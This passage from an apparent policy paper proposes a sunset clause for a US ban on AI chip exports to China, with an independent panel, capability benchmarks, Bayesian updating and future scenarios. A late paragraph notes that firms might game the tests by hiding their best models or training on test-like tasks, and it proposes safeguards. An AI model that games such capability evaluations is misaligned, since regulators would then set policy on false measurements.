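|---|---|
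| Assumptions | AI that can do most paid remote work as well as a professional will exist by the end of 2030. Until then, China cannot make enough comparable chips for itself |
| Indicators | Three tests of AI ability, and China's yearly output of AI chips |
| Who measures | An independent panel with access to companies' unreleased models. Congress's auditors at GAO appoint it, and no member may have a financial interest in AI or chips |
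| Levels that count | A "slow" and a "fast" level for each AI test. For chips, Chinese output equal to a quarter of Nvidia's computing power |
| Timetable | A report by 1 March 2028 and every 18 months after that, or earlier if two AI tests reach the fast level |
| Default | Each finding has a stated result, which takes effect without a vote |
| Override | The president may delay a result once, for 180 days, by publishing which assumption or measurement is wrong and why. Congress may change a result by passing a law |
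| Final end | The ban ends on 30 June 2031 unless Congress passes a new one |

The panel would compare the best results at the end of 2027 with these levels:

| AI test | Recent result | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New freelance projects, like those in the Remote Labor Index | 41% | Below 60% | Above 90% |
| Software tasks completed with 80% reliability | About 3 hours | Below 20 hours | Above 80 hours |
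| Share of a human research method's gain that AI achieves without having seen the method | 15% | Below 50% | 100% or more |

The levels for software tasks come from two possible trends. By the end of 2027, the May 2026 figure will reach about 20 hours if it doubles every seven months, or about 83 hours if it doubles every four. The panel would need new, longer tasks to measure figures this high, so Congress should pay for them now, as it did for particle research.

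A finding of "slow" or "fast" would require at least two tests to agree. Any other combination would count as mixed. Suppose an official starts with a 50% probability that the first assumption is right, and judges the chances of each finding as follows:

| Finding | Chance if the assumption is right | Chance if it is wrong | Updated probability that it is right | Default result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
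| Slow | 15% | 70% | 18% | The ban ends on 30 June 2028, and BIS judges applications case by case |
| Mixed | 25% | 20% | 56% | The ban continues for 18 months |
| Fast | 60% | 10% | 86% | The ban continues, and its limit falls to a TPP of 4,800 within 30 days |

For the slow finding, for example, the updated probability is

(0.5 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 18%.

If the ban's cost equals 30% of the benefit it would bring under a correct forecast, the ban is worth keeping after a mixed or fast finding but not after a slow one. If Chinese output were high, the ban would end regardless of the AI test results, because it would then deny China little.

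The clause must also cover the case where no report arrives. The ban would then continue for six months and end, and exporters or members of Congress could ask a court to order the report. Lawsuits got several overdue air-quality reviews started. However, the 2018 export-control law exempts BIS from most such challenges, so Congress would have to grant the right to sue explicitly.

The rules for overriding a result are meant to prevent the kind of bargaining that shaped the controls in 2025. A president could still disagree with the panel, but could not give a trade concession as the reason. Secret evidence would go to the congressional committees with a public summary. BIS could keep closing technical gaps by rule, for example when a company redesigns a chip to fall just below the limit.

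### How the clause would work in two possible futures

In the first future, AI progress stalls. By the end of 2027, the best model succeeds on 52% of new freelance projects and completes 14-hour software tasks, but AI achieves only 30% of the gain from a human research method. The panel reports a finding of slow progress in March 2028. The president delays the result until late December, arguing that companies have hidden their best models. But the panel has already tested those models, and the ban ends.

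BIS then licenses chips case by case. To limit the damage if the panel is wrong, the clause could cap first-year sales at the computing power of 200,000 H200s, about a fifth of what the January 2026 rule might have allowed. If AI progress resumed in 2029, an early report could restore the ban. China would keep the chips it had already bought, but the cap would have kept their number small. Under the open-ended ban in the original AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, Nvidia would still be losing sales because of a forecast that had probably failed.

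In the second future, progress speeds up. By June 2027 the best model succeeds on 93% of freelance projects and completes 90-hour software tasks. The panel reports early, in July, and by late August the limit has fallen to 4,800, so BIS can no longer license the H200. If the panel had waited for its scheduled report, Chinese companies could have kept buying H200s until the following spring.

The clause would still have come too late for the H200s that China bought before August, because it could not recall them. RAND's question about warning time is a reason to start the ban at once rather than wait for a finding, even a fast one. By the time the tests show that decisive AI is close, the most important sales may already have happened.

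The final end date also matters in this scenario. If AI reaches the stated level in 2029, the ban will have either achieved its original purpose or failed. Congress might still want to deny China chips, but it would need to give a new reason and hold a vote.

### Objections to expiry dates and triggers

A rival may wait for a control with a fixed end date to expire. Chinese companies might postpone moving their software to Huawei's chips if they expected to be able to buy Nvidia's again in 2028. But that delay would partly help the United States by depriving Huawei of customers, and waiting is a poor strategy if very capable AI is close. The greater danger is that China exaggerates its chip output to get the ban lifted early, so the panel should check official figures against factory equipment, electricity use and chips that it buys and takes apart.

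Allies may be less willing to join a temporary control, since their companies would lose sales for something that might soon end. The Netherlands, for example, would risk ASML's sales to China. The lapsed control on satellite-image software supports this objection, because it expired before talks with other countries had finished. Yet Washington's unexplained reversals have also damaged trust, and Hoefer warns that partners who find American policy unpredictable may develop AI without the United States. Allies would at least know what to expect if the conditions were published. They could also nominate some of the panel's members. Controls on chipmaking machines need longer terms, because they take years to have their full effect.

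Companies have a similar complaint. McCray and colleagues suspect that firms prefer a badly designed rule to a changing one, because a change can ruin their business plans. The clause would not remove this problem, since Nvidia could not know in 2026 which chips it could sell in late 2028. But it could estimate the odds by following the published test results. Companies got no such warning before the H20 ban of April 2025 or its reversal three months later.

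Deadlines can also invite brinkmanship, as they did in the fights over Section 702. Here the usual deadlines would not require a vote, because each finding already has a default result. Opponents of that result would have to pass a law to change it, because blocking legislation would leave it in place. Each side could still use the final end date as leverage. That date falls about six months after Congress would normally pass its annual defence act, so Congress could try to renew the policy in that act and still have time to try again if that failed.

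Companies with a stake in the result, such as Nvidia and Anthropic, might try to influence the tests behind the indicators, and developers could hide their best models or train them on tasks similar to those in the tests. Using new secret tasks, getting access to unreleased models and requiring two tests to agree would make this harder but not impossible. If the panel suspected cheating, it should report a mixed finding, which would keep the ban for another 18 months. A company that wanted the ban to continue would then benefit from creating confusion, so the panel also needs the power to fine companies that mislead it.

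Officials could choose forecasts to suit the policy they already want. Buchanan's and Sacks's timelines both fit their chip policies, although either may have formed his forecast first. Setting the levels before anyone knows the results would help prevent this. A supporter of the ban who truly expects powerful AI by 2030 should think a finding of slow progress unlikely, and so lose little by agreeing to end the ban if that happens. An opponent who expects slow progress can accept the fast level for the same reason. If either side refuses every level that could count against its policy, its position probably does not depend on the forecast.
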